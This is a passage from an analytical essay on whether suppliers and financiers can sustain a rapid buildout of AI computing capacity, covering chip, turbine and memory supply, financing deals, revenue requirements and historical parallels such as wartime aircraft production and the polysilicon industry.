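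A chipmaker buys machine tools to replace old ones and to expand. If it replaces 5% of its tools a year and adds 10% more, its orders equal 15% of the tools it owns. If it expands by 40% instead, its orders triple to 45%. Demand for equipment thus depends on how fast its users are growing, not on how large they are, which economists call the accelerator principle.

Here is what happens to a toolmaker whose customers start with 1,000 tools and go through a two-year boom:

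| Year | Customers' growth | Tools at the start of the year | Tools ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 150 |
| 2 | 40% | 1,100 | 495 |
| 3 | 40% | 1,540 | 693 |
| 4 | 10% | 2,156 | 323 |

In year 4, orders fall by two-thirds as a share of the tools in use, from 45% to 15%. The number of tools ordered falls by a little over half, because the customers are larger than before. Although the customers keep growing, a toolmaker that built a plant for 693 tools a year can sell only 323. Filling that plant would take another eight years of 10% growth. Orders would fall if customers' growth dropped from 40% to anything below about 27%.

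ASML aims to make about 110 EUV tools in 2028, which would bring the number in use to roughly 535. Few of those will need replacing by then, so if chipmakers wanted to increase the number in use by only 10% in 2029, they would buy about 54 tools, half of what ASML could make. Zeiss would need to make only half as many mirrors, and the companies that sell machinery to Zeiss would get hardly any orders except for replacements.

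The same arithmetic applies to AI chips, which companies buy mainly to expand. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity grows from 100 to 250 units in one year and to 375 the next. Companies add 150 units in the first year and 125 in the second, so additions fall by a sixth even though capacity grows by half. If each unit of chip area also delivers 35% more computing power than the year before, the second year's chips take 38% fewer wafers to make. Chipmakers whose fabs had been full would then have idle production lines and no reason to buy more machines for AI.

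Such an abrupt slowdown may never come, but it could start for reasons unrelated to how useful AI is. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, says chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slowed their spending. He names funding costs and a decision by AI labs to develop new models more slowly as possible causes.

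### Orders that nobody needs

Suppliers also have reason to doubt the orders they receive. Swings in demand tend to get larger at each step back from the final customer, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. A shop that sells 10% more may order 20% more, to refill its shelves and prepare for further growth. The wholesaler does the same with the shop's order, so the factory's orders grow much more than the shop's sales did. Buying in large batches and buying early to avoid a price rise both make the swings worse.

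For AI, the most important reason is probably that rationing leads customers to order more than they need. Suppose customers need 100 turbines, but the makers can supply only 80 and divide them in proportion to orders. A customer that needs ten gets eight. By ordering 12.5 it could get nearly ten, but if everyone does that, total orders rise to 125 and each customer still gets the same share as before. If the makers expand to meet all 125 orders, a fifth of their capacity will be idle, because customers will cancel their remaining orders once they have what they need.

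Britain's queue for electricity connections shows how far requests can exceed committed demand. The queue tripled in seven months, but of the 73 gigawatts requested for data centres, only about 20 belonged to projects with a final investment decision. Some of the others are real projects, but their owners won't commit money until they know when they can connect. Still, a grid company that built for all 73 gigawatts would build about 3.6 times what the committed projects need.

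Patel thinks chip suppliers make the opposite error and build too little. He says OpenAI and Anthropic know they need some amount X, but Nvidia builds "X - 1" and companies further up the supply chain build even less, in some cases half of X. Small shortfalls compound. If Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Zeiss each plan for 10% less than their customer wants, Zeiss plans for only 66% of what the AI developers want, and the number of mirrors it makes eventually limits what everyone else can build. Patel says suppliers keep telling his firm that its forecasts are too high, and when a forecast comes true they say the same about the next year's. He has an interest in defending those forecasts because he sells them, but ASML has raised its plans twice since he said this.

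Suppliers that expect customers to inflate their orders plan to supply less than customers ask for, even when the orders are honest, and this gives customers more reason to inflate them. TSMC adds to the problem when it doesn't raise prices during a shortage, because customers can't show how much they need a wafer by paying more for it and have to show it some other way.

TSMC therefore looks for other evidence of demand. By Patel's account, when Nvidia wanted more N3 wafers, TSMC checked whether the makers of memory and circuit boards had enough capacity for the same products. A request for processors is more believable if the buyer can also get the parts that go with them. According to Stratechery, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, spent three or four months before January 2026 asking his customers, and their customers, whether their demand was real.

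### SoftBank's spare turbines

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that has put almost $65 billion into OpenAI, reserved more than 13 gigawatts of gas turbines, about 50% more than it needed. On 10 November 2026 it reported a $3.7 billion loss on power equipment. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the company had hurried to secure equipment and would now carry out "a thorough reassessment" (Lee, *SoftBank posts $7 bn loss as US data centre costs mount*).

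About $2.9 billion of SoftBank's loss on excess power equipment orders was non-refundable advance payments, and another $880 million was the cost of changing and settling contracts. Jolyen (2026) reports in *SoftBank Reports $3.7 Billion Loss From Excess AI Power Equipment Orders* that SoftBank had paid about $9.5 billion in advance, so it lost roughly 30% of that. SoftBank may recover up to $2.1 billion in rebates if it buys more equipment later.

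In UA.News' *SoftBank lost more than $3 billion on gas turbine orders*, Peter Gardett, who heads the energy intelligence company Noreva, says SoftBank's energy subsidiary could get turbines sooner only by reserving too many. This is an example of the rationing problem, but rationing may not explain the whole loss. Financial Times' *SoftBank’s failed bet on gas turbines for AI drove $3.7bn charge* (2026) reports that the company ordered too many small turbines while the industry was moving to more efficient models.

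Reports also disagree on when SoftBank started. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, says about two years ago, while Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *SoftBank* (2026), a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says late 2025. If the later date is right, SoftBank joined the queue when the shortage was well known and padded orders were most likely.

Most of the reservations were with GE Vernova, which should lose little. Apart from the 9.2-gigawatt plant that SoftBank still plans in Ohio, the reservations come to about 4 gigawatts, or 3% of GE Vernova's 122-gigawatt backlog. Allyson Gordon of the bank UBS thinks plenty of other customers would take the turbines, perhaps at higher prices, according to Freedom Bunker's *Could Be First Shoe To Drop* (2026). The Business Times reports that the price of gas-fired generating equipment has tripled, which makes her view plausible. GE Vernova's shares fell sharply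 anyway because investors feared more cancellations.

SoftBank's loss gives turbine makers a reason to distrust their order books, but it also shows that deposits can protect them. Deposits protect them much less in a general slump, when nobody else wants the cancelled turbines. Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders* (2026) puts the usual reservation charge at tens of millions of dollars per gigawatt. A charge of $50 million would be about 3% of the cost of a one-gigawatt combined-cycle plant, which may cover a missed sale but not an idle factory. SoftBank's advance payments averaged over $700 million per gigawatt, so it had evidently begun to pay for equipment as well as reserve it.

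### Several suppliers, the same customers

In November 2026 Sam Altman warned that several chipmakers were planning their expansion around the same few customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fakti.bg, those customers' combined orders might not justify all the new capacity, because they can only build data centres so fast. Altman said supply was behind demand for now, and he still expected the need for compute to keep rising in the long run.

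A buyer usually benefits when its suppliers build too much, since a surplus lowers prices. That makes Altman's warning somewhat more credible, though he may also have wanted to prepare suppliers for smaller orders from OpenAI.

OpenAI's announcements show how the overlap can arise. In 2025 it announced partnerships with Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Oracle for more than 30 gigawatts in total, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks* (2026). Oracle provides data centres and the other three provide chips, so the same gigawatt may appear in two of the announcements. The three chipmakers could also be competing for some of the same sites. If each builds for its full announced share, together they will build more than OpenAI can use.

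Some customers share the suppliers' caution. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year to $9–10 billion in 2025. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion in 2027, but at fivefold growth it would reach only about $250 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that if he bought $1 trillion of compute and earned even $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If he bought that much, a forecast of AI's abilities that was right but a year early would be enough to bankrupt the company.

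Patel thinks this caution has hurt Anthropic. He says the company deliberately signed for less compute than it thought it could use, then had to turn to lower-quality providers at the last minute when its revenue rose faster than expected. OpenAI signed far more contracts and had access to more compute.

### Is TSMC the brake?

Stratechery blames the chip shortage on TSMC's caution. The company raised its capital spending sharply in 2021, because of pandemic shortages and hopes for 5G phones, but cut it in both 2023 and 2024, just as the hyperscalers were starting to spend heavily on AI. It raised spending by 37% in 2025, to $41 billion, and in January 2026 planned to spend $52–56 billion that year. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said the 2026 spending would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. The new capacity was meant for 2028 and 2029.

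He also said he was "very nervous" and that careless investment would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. Stratechery accepts that his caution is rational. Nearly all of a chip manufacturer's costs are for buildings and machines, and those costs stay the same when orders fall. Too much capacity can also push prices down for years. But by avoiding that risk, TSMC leaves the hyperscalers with the risk of losing revenue whenever they can't get enough chips. That loss is harder to see because it doesn't bankrupt any company.

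TSMC and its customers can disagree about whether to build a new fab even if they have the same forecast. Suppose, with invented figures, that a block of capacity costs TSMC $40 million. It brings in $100 million if customers use it and nothing if they don't, so TSMC should build it only if the chance of use is above 40%. If the chips would earn the customers another $150 million, TSMC and its customers together can expect to gain from building whenever the chance is above 16%. At a 25% chance, TSMC expects to lose $15 million and its customers expect to gain $37.5 million.

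Stratechery argues that only competition will make TSMC accept more risk. If Samsung or Intel could take its customers, TSMC would have to invest more to keep them, and its rivals' fabs would add capacity too. But adapting a chip to another company's process takes years, and the resulting chip may be worse, so each customer prefers to stay with TSMC.

The memory industry gives some reason to doubt that competition ensures enough capacity. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron compete with one another, yet all three held back on expansion after their losses in 2023, and memory is now scarcer than processors. Gas turbines also have three large makers, and buyers face long waits. Competition may lead to more capacity over a whole cycle, but a slump can stop competitors from investing just as it can stop a monopolist.

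TSMC also had much better reasons for caution in 2023 than it has now. AI then used very little of its advanced output, and some of those lines were reportedly running below capacity, so TSMC had little reason to double its orders for new machines. By 2025 the lines were filling up.

TSMC now earns enough to absorb a large mistake. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $46.7 billion and an operating margin of 58.7%, according to 聯合新聞網, or about $27 billion of operating profit. If TSMC built an extra $20 billion of fabs that stood empty, writing them off over five years would cost about $1 billion a quarter. A slump would also reduce revenue from its existing fabs, so the full loss would be larger. But if its costs didn't change, TSMC's revenue could still fall by more than half before it made an operating loss.

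TSMC has become more willing to expand since January. It now plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, about 50% more than in 2025, and in October Wei said he had no intention of leaving "food on the table for others". But Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC kept its spending plan unchanged in October while raising its forecast of sales growth from a little over 40% to 44%. Four hyperscalers' capital spending was 84% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Higher memory prices account for part of that increase, so it isn't strictly comparable with TSMC's 50%, but TSMC still seems to be expanding more slowly than its final customers.

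### Who pays if the demand disappears?

In the example of the fab with a 25% chance of use, the customers could pay TSMC $20 million in advance that they would never get back. TSMC would then expect to gain $5 million and the customers $17.5 million, so the fab would be worth building for both. AI companies and their suppliers have used several contracts of this kind:

| Arrangement | What the customer stands to lose | Use in 2025 and 2026 |
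|---|---|---|
| Non-cancellable orders | the price of the goods | Nvidia used them to get wafers from TSMC ahead of Google and Amazon |
| Long-term supply contracts | the price of goods it no longer needs | common for memory; SK Hynix has 14, typically for five years |
| Prepayments and deposits | the money paid in advance | usual for large turbines; SoftBank paid $9.5 billion for power equipment |
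| Plants funded by the customer | much of the cost of the plant | rare; Elon Musk plans Terafab, and TSMC is discussing whether to use it |
| Grid deposits and connection charges | the deposit and some upgrade costs | usual for large sites; Britain's regulator proposed stricter terms in 2026 |

Patel said in March 2026 that Nvidia had $90 billion of long-term contracts and was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers. He also said a big part of Google's planned capital spending for the year was deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Micron has contracts for more than 75% of its deliveries in fiscal 2027, and Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, has sold nearly all its 2027 capacity, according to Fakti.bg.

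Most of these contracts guarantee sales from factories that already exist or will soon open. They are less help to a company deciding whether to build a new one. If a memory maker signs a five-year contract today and a new factory takes two to three years to build, the contract covers only the factory's first two or three years of production. The company still has to find customers for the rest of the factory's life. A customer that pays for the factory shares that risk, but few customers have been willing to do so.

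OpenAI has looked to the American government to take on part of the risk. In November 2025 Altman said the company had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories with the government but had not formally applied for any. According to CNA's *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not for data centers*, he ruled out guarantees for its data centres a day after his finance chief said she hoped the government would help guarantee financing for the chips in them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

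These contracts all depend on the customer's ability to pay, which can change much faster than a supplier can build. Patel says suppliers refused to sign with OpenAI for about four months because it didn't have the money. They became willing again after it raised $110 billion. Lee reports that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI tried to raise $30 billion and got about $11 billion.

A guarantee from a richer company can solve this, but the risk may then return to a supplier. SoftBank plans an eight-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI next to its Ohio power plant, and Nvidia has discussed guaranteeing about $250 billion of the financing, according to Tom's Hardware. If OpenAI failed to pay, Nvidia would both lose one of its largest customers and owe that customer's debts.

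## Who could pay for ten or a hundred times as much?

Suppliers ask for deposits and guarantees because a single large site can cost more than an AI developer earns in a year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, according to The Information. At $50 billion each, the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026 would cost $1 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year.

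World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. A little over a quarter of that, about $32 trillion, goes into investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories.

| Gigawatts added in a year | Cost at $50 billion each | Share of world output | Share of world investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1 trillion | 0.8% | 3% |
| 200 | $10 trillion | 8% | 31% |
| 2,000 | $100 trillion | 83% | over 300% |

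Nobody could pay the amount in the last row, and the amount in the middle row is almost a third of all investment worldwide. But a tenfold increase in computing capacity needs much less than ten times the money, because a dollar buys more computing power every year.

### Who gets the money?

Estimates of the cost of a gigawatt range from $35 billion (Bernstein Research, relayed by the blog Techflie, 2025) to Huang's $50 billion. They may differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. If the whole site draws 1.3 times as much power as its servers, that is only $34 billion per gigawatt of total power. Prices are also rising with each chip generation. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives the latest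 estimate.

Bernstein attributes 39% of the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity to AI processors and nearly a third to mechanical and electrical systems. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, those systems include generators and turbines (about 6% of the total), transformers (5%), backup power supplies (4%) and cooling (4%). The chip factories that make the processors receive only 3–4%.

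Much of the money spent on processors is profit for Nvidia. At $35 billion a gigawatt, the 39% spent on processors is $13.7 billion. If Nvidia keeps about 75% of that after manufacturing costs, roughly its recent margin, its gross profit is $10.2 billion, or 29% of the cost of the whole site. If competition from Google's and Amazon's chips forced the margin down to 40%, the same processors would sell for $5.7 billion. A gigawatt would then cost $27 billion, and each dollar would buy 1.3 times as much compute.

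Cutting memory makers' profits may now save as much as cutting Nvidia's. Bernstein's 2025 estimate gives memory makers only 3–4% of the cost, but TrendForce puts memory at 47% of the big cloud companies' spending in 2026. If that is right, halving the price of memory would cut their spending by almost a quarter. But there is a limit to how far memory prices can fall, as there is for Nvidia's margin.

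### How much do cheaper chips help?

Nesov expected computing power per dollar to improve about 1.4-fold a year. Patel says that every two years Nvidia triples or quadruples a chip's performance and raises its price by 50–100%, which works out to a 1.2- to 1.6-fold improvement in performance per dollar each year. Even eliminating Nvidia's entire gross profit would save only as much as one year of progress at the 1.4-fold rate.

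If annual additions of compute now cost $1 trillion and grow by a factor of g each year, then after t years they cost

$1 trillion × (g ÷ 1.4)^t

| Growth in annual additions | Growth in spending | Yearly spending once additions are tenfold | Once they are a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 1.8 times a year | $4.3 trillion | $18 trillion |
| 2 times a year | 1.4 times a year | $3.3 trillion | $11 trillion |
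| 1.5 times a year | 1.07 times a year | $1.5 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

On the current trend, a tenfold increase in yearly additions would cost about 4% of today's world output, and a hundredfold increase about 15%. If additions grow by only 50% a year, a hundredfold increase would cost less than 2% but take eleven years. These figures depend heavily on how fast chips get cheaper. If the computing capacity a dollar buys grew 1.2 times a year, the hundredfold increase on the current trend would cost $40 trillion a year, more than the world's total investment today.

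### When profits stopped being enough

For years the hyperscalers paid for data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending, and they can save it or pay it to shareholders.

In the first nine months of 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle exceeded their operating cash flow for the first time in data going back to 2011. Their cash flow rose 29% to $543 billion, but their capital spending doubled to $557 billion, according to a Reuters analysis of company accounts reported in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026).

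Capital spending now takes 103% of the companies' cash flow, up from about 66% a year earlier. Spending doubled because cash flow rose 1.29-fold and the share of it spent on building rose 1.56-fold. Like AI's rising share of chip production, the move from spending two-thirds of cash flow to spending all of it can add to growth only once.

The companies have already made the easiest cuts. They reduced share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion, and Alphabet and Meta have bought back no shares this year. They still paid $37 billion in dividends, which investors expect them to maintain.

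Epoch AI fitted trends to the same five companies' filings up to early 2026. Capital spending was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, so on these trends spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and it did. Epoch AI expected this to happen at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but both had negative free cash flow by the third quarter of 2026. AI spending was not the only cause at Alphabet, whose figure included a $5.2 billion European fine and a build-up of unsold TPU systems. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over, partly because late deliveries held down its spending.

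If both trends continue from the 2026 figures, the five companies will need over $1 trillion a year in outside funding by 2028. Epoch AI calls its trends simple extrapolations, and the new data centres may make cash flow grow faster. 第一财经, a Chinese business news service, reports that S&P Global Ratings expects negative free operating cash flow at these five companies and SpaceX in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only by 2029.

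A company's managers can approve a new site themselves until the company spends more than it earns. Lenders or new shareholders then also have to agree, and they can change their minds quickly. In October 2026, Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in a day after it reported its results, the largest one-day fall in its history. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) attributes that month's losses in technology shares to doubts about how quickly AI spending would pay off, made worse by rising borrowing costs.

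### Borrowing against a customer's promise

Large, profitable companies usually turn to bonds next, because they can borrow cheaply and shareholders keep any gains. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter, more than the $42.4 billion its operations generated. Alphabet raised about $29 billion.

An AI developer with a short track record can't borrow that cheaply, so its suppliers and landlords help arrange the financing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing data centres for Anthropic. Anthropic announced its plans for these data centres when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

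The larger deal pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems with private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of publicly traded bonds or ordinary bank loans. Funds managed by Apollo, with Blackstone and several banks, agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up for the deal. That company buys the server racks in about 16 stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money by selling the racks or leasing them to another customer.

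Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of any remaining loss, up to $29 billion. The lenders get different interest rates depending on their protection:

| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | US government bond yield plus 1 percentage point | repaid before B, backed by Broadcom |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | repaid before B, backed by Broadcom |
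| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | repaid last, no backing |

Paying the B rate on the A2 loan would cost another $660 million a year. The guarantee on A2 is worth at most that much, because A2's lower rate also reflects that its lenders get repaid first.

Five companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres for the same purpose. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic. Google covers part of the rent if Fluidstack fails to pay. The debt for one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, carries 7.75% interest even with Google's support, probably because lenders worry about construction delays. Together, the chip and building loans come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to the general estimates.

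Leases like these also make the hyperscalers' cash figures understate their obligations, because a company that signs a long lease commits to years of payments but pays little at first. Epoch AI's comparison of spending and cash flow therefore leaves out new finance leases.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The deals are good evidence that investors will lend tens of billions of dollars against an AI company's future payments, but weaker evidence that they will lend the much larger sums needed next. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by the end of 2028. On the first deal's terms, that would require about $690 billion of loans and up to $580 billion of guarantees, though repayments would reduce the amount outstanding.

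Broadcom would have to honour those guarantees just when it was losing its biggest customers. Nvidia would run the same risk by guaranteeing OpenAI's data centre in Ohio. Companies that Nvidia backs could provide about a quarter of its revenue next year, according to Fakti.bg.

Selling shares avoids interest payments but dilutes existing owners' stakes. In June Alphabet sold $84.75 billion of ordinary and convertible shares, and its share price fell 6% over the next month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). Meta has announced a $95 billion sale of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of a Financial Times report. SpaceX, which listed its shares in June, will compete for the same investors' money. It plans to spend $278 billion in 2027,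 up from $88 billion this year.

### CoreWeave's interest bill

Smaller cloud companies show what happens when investors become less willing to fund them. CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $3.7 billion for the third quarter, 168% more than a year earlier, and signed contracts worth about $132.5 billion in future revenue. But its interest expense was $846 million, against operating income of $207 million, and it had a net loss of $709 million. It expects to pay over $1 billion in interest in the fourth quarter. Its capital spending for the year, $37–39 billion, will be almost three times its revenue.

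CoreWeave owes nearly $47 billion and pays about 7% interest on it. Yields on some of its bonds recently passed 16%, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave raises forecast after 168% revenue growth* (2026). If it borrowed at that rate, every new $10 billion would cost $1.6 billion a year in interest, more than the adjusted operating income it expects for all of 2026.

CoreWeave's finance chief has ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company at current yields through 2027. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports that CoreWeave expects customer prepayments and partners such as Nvidia to fund most of its 2027 spending. Shares in IREN, another cloud company, fell 42% in a month after its net debt rose from $216 million to $4.4 billion.

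CoreWeave's chief executive says it could sell all its capacity today, and rents for its older chips rose 30–50% in one quarter. Investors can evidently cut off funding even while demand exceeds supply. A richer company might build the same sites instead, but the hyperscalers now need outside money too.

### What would AI have to earn?

The computing capacity built in a year pays for itself if customers spend enough on it during the life of the equipment. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running one gigawatt of server power costs $8.5 billion a year, including a normal return for lenders and shareholders. Electricity is about $0.6 billion of that. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the servers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

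AI companies also have researchers, salespeople and training runs to pay for, so their revenue has to exceed the cost of serving customers. In March Patel estimated that Anthropic needed $40 billion of compute to earn $60 billion, which leaves a gross margin of one-third. The table shows what customers would have to pay each year for 20 gigawatts, assuming that all of it serves them:

| Life of the servers | Yearly cost of 20 gigawatts | Revenue needed at a margin of one-third | Revenue needed at a 60% margin |
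|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $260 billion | $390 billion | $650 billion |
| Epoch AI's standard assumption | $170 billion | $255 billion | $425 billion |
| 7 years | $140 billion | $210 billion | $350 billion |

This revenue has to continue for as long as the equipment lasts, and the next year's construction requires additional revenue. AI companies earn nothing directly from the capacity they use for research, so they have to earn more from the rest.

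Anthropic's revenue was running at over $47 billion a year in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February, according to Epoch AI. Both figures are unaudited run rates, which scale up revenue from a shorter period to a full year, and both have grown since. But even assuming Epoch AI's standard server life and the lower margin, paying for 20 gigawatts would take annual revenue of about three and a half times the two figures combined.

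The cloud companies' figures look better. Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses had about $110 billion in revenue in the third quarter, $39 billion more than a year earlier, according to growth rates reported by 第一财经. At a yearly rate, that increase is $157 billion, close to the yearly cost of 20 gigawatts. These quarterly results are unaudited too, although the companies file them with regulators. They also include ordinary cloud services and Google's sales of TPU systems. Some of the growth is rent from AI developers, who pay part of it with investors' money. Adding the growth to the developers' revenue would count some money twice.

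Investors disagree most about how long chips stay useful. Michael Burry, an investor sceptical of the boom, says three years or less. Patel argues that an H100 is worth more now than it was three years ago because it can run better models at lower cost. CoreWeave's rising rents support his argument, but they also reflect the shortage of new chips. Patel estimates that an H100's rent would fall to about 70 cents an hour if buyers could get as many of Nvidia's Rubin chips as they wanted. A building boom that ended the shortage would therefore reduce the value of the chips companies already owned.

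To pay for the larger increases, AI companies would need revenue equal to a noticeable share of the world's income. If they added 60 gigawatts a year and the equipment lasted five years, about 300 gigawatts would be in use. If each gigawatt cost $8.5 billion a year and companies earned a margin of one-third, customers would have to pay $3.8 trillion a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the world's labour income at $50 trillion a year, so customers would be paying about 8% of that. At 200 gigawatts a year, they would have to pay nearly $13 trillion, or about a quarter of all labour income. Customers would spend that much only if AI could do a large part of the world's paid work.

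### The case for spending $25 trillion

The economic model in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) assumes that AI can eventually pay for increases of this size. More investment buys more compute, more compute automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. A single planner decides how much the whole world consumes and invests. In the default version, the planner also knows in advance how much compute it will take to automate each share of human work.

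Under these assumptions, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The figure is so high because, if full automation is worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, bringing it forward by even a year or two justifies an enormous expense.

*GATE* does make rapid expansion costly. Let x be the compute added in a year divided by the existing stock. The average price of that compute, as a multiple of its price without any hurry, is

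((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × x)

where a and χ determine how steeply costs rise. *GATE* sets χ above 2, so total costs rise faster than the square of the speed. With a = 1 and χ = 3, chosen here for illustration, adding 10% to the stock costs 1.1 times the normal price per unit. Growing it 2.5-fold costs 3.3 times the normal price, and growing it tenfold in one year costs 37 times. The model also assumes that 30% of the compute stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

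Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, find some of its results implausible. They consider its prediction that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely. To make the model more cautious, they assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, but this barely changed the initial investment. When they added a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, the initial investment fell to 15% of world output, still around $16 trillion.

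They suggest several reasons why real investors spend so much less, including possible regulation, high taxes on AI profits and the unknown cost of automating physical work. They can't tell which reason matters most, and they accept that the model itself may be wrong. Even so, they take its result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

That inference is a weak guide to what anyone will finance, because a planner counts every benefit to consumers and a lender counts only what the borrower can repay. Amazon also has to find buyers for its bonds, whereas the planner can claim a quarter of world output without anyone's consent.

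Epoch AI's Edelman and Ho also point out that *GATE* doesn't explicitly include the years it takes to build data centres and fabs. The model adds a cost for building faster, so a planner with enough money can always get more compute this year. At $50 billion a gigawatt, $25 trillion would pay for 500 gigawatts, but no one could have bought the chips or turbines for that much capacity in 2025 at any price. It is 25 times what Patel expected the United States to add in 2026.

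## Have other industries grown tenfold or a hundredfold this fast?

At least one industry has grown this fast. Between 1939 and 1944, American factories raised their yearly output of warplanes by a factor of 50 to 100, which means it multiplied by an average of 2.2 to 2.5 each year. Annual additions of AI computing capacity have grown at about the same pace since 2024. The refined silicon, solar panel and optical fibre industries also boomed later, and all three ended up with far more capacity than their customers wanted.

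### Warplanes, 1939 to 1944

Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* puts American output at 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, a 105-fold increase. The 1939 figure may be too low. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* counts 143 military aircraft in January 1939 alone, and a full year at that rate would make the increase only 56-fold.

The planes also got bigger. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1944), monthly deliveries rose from 1,000 planes in early 1941 to between 8,000 and 9,000 in 1944, while the total weight delivered each month, including spare parts, rose 25-fold. Ilzetzki (2023) calculates in *Learning by Necessity* that aircraft purchases peaked at 10% of pre-war American GDP. By comparison, capital spending by the five largest cloud companies was 2.3% of GDP in the first nine months of 2026.

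Aircraft makers began with a lot of idle time because most of their plants worked little more than one shift a day, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history. American factories typically ran about 35% of the hours in a week, but the median airframe plant had reached 52% by the end of 1942.

New buildings came next, and foreign customers paid for many of the early ones. Britain and France had committed $123 million to American aircraft plants by February 1941. The industry's floor space grew from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 25.5 million two years later. Engine plants, which the Air Corps expected to be the main bottleneck, grew 3.7-fold.

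Car companies also helped, in both converted factories and new ones. Thorpe's *Appendix 3.2*, a list of wartime plants, marks Ford's sites in Hamilton and Milford, Ohio, as converted and Chevrolet's in Tonawanda, New York, as new construction. No source gives the overall split between converted and new plants. The companies' knowledge of mass production probably mattered at least as much as their buildings, because aircraft makers still built planes largely by hand in 1940.

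Even in wartime, manufacturers refused to expand at their own risk. In June 1940 Congress cut the maximum profit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8% of cost, and the companies stopped signing. They also wanted to write off new plants against tax in five years instead of 16 to 20, in case the emergency ended early. Seven weeks after Congress had voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33. Congress gave way in October, but many companies and banks still thought the risk too high. The government eventually paid almost 90% of the cost of expansion and conversion, often by building a plant itself and letting a manufacturer run it.

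The aircraft plants were nearly all ready by the end of 1942, more than four years after the first large British and French orders. Much of the growth after that came from using them better. Between January 1942 and the peak, hours worked and floor space each grew about 2.5-fold, while the number of planes grew 3.5-fold. In 1944 the United States built almost twice the 50,000 planes that President Roosevelt had asked for in May 1940, a number the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets had estimated was beyond the country's capacity.

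Wartime demand then ended abruptly. A bomber plant in Kansas City stopped production on 17 August 1945, and by November it had no workers. General Motors moved in that December and was making cars there by the following June, according to Air & Space's *This hastily constructed plant produced 6,608 bombers during World War II*.

### Silicon for solar panels, 2004 to 2011

Solar cells and computer chips both start as polysilicon, silicon refined to very high purity. At first, solar companies bought so little that the chip industry's scrap met most of their needs. In 1998 they used 2,300 tonnes of silicon, of which 2,100 was scrap, according to Sun & Wind Energy (2005). By 2004 they used 10,600 tonnes. The supply of scrap had hardly grown, so refiners had to make the other 8,000 tonnes for them. Chipmakers needed a fairly steady 20,000 to 25,000 tonnes a year, according to *What's next for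 polysilicon?* (Barrows, 2021).

Much of solar's early growth depended on excess capacity at polysilicon refiners. The refiners had expanded for chip booms that ended in 1998 and 2000, and they used the spare capacity to make a cheaper, less pure grade of polysilicon for solar cells. AI companies later used spare chip capacity in much the same way.

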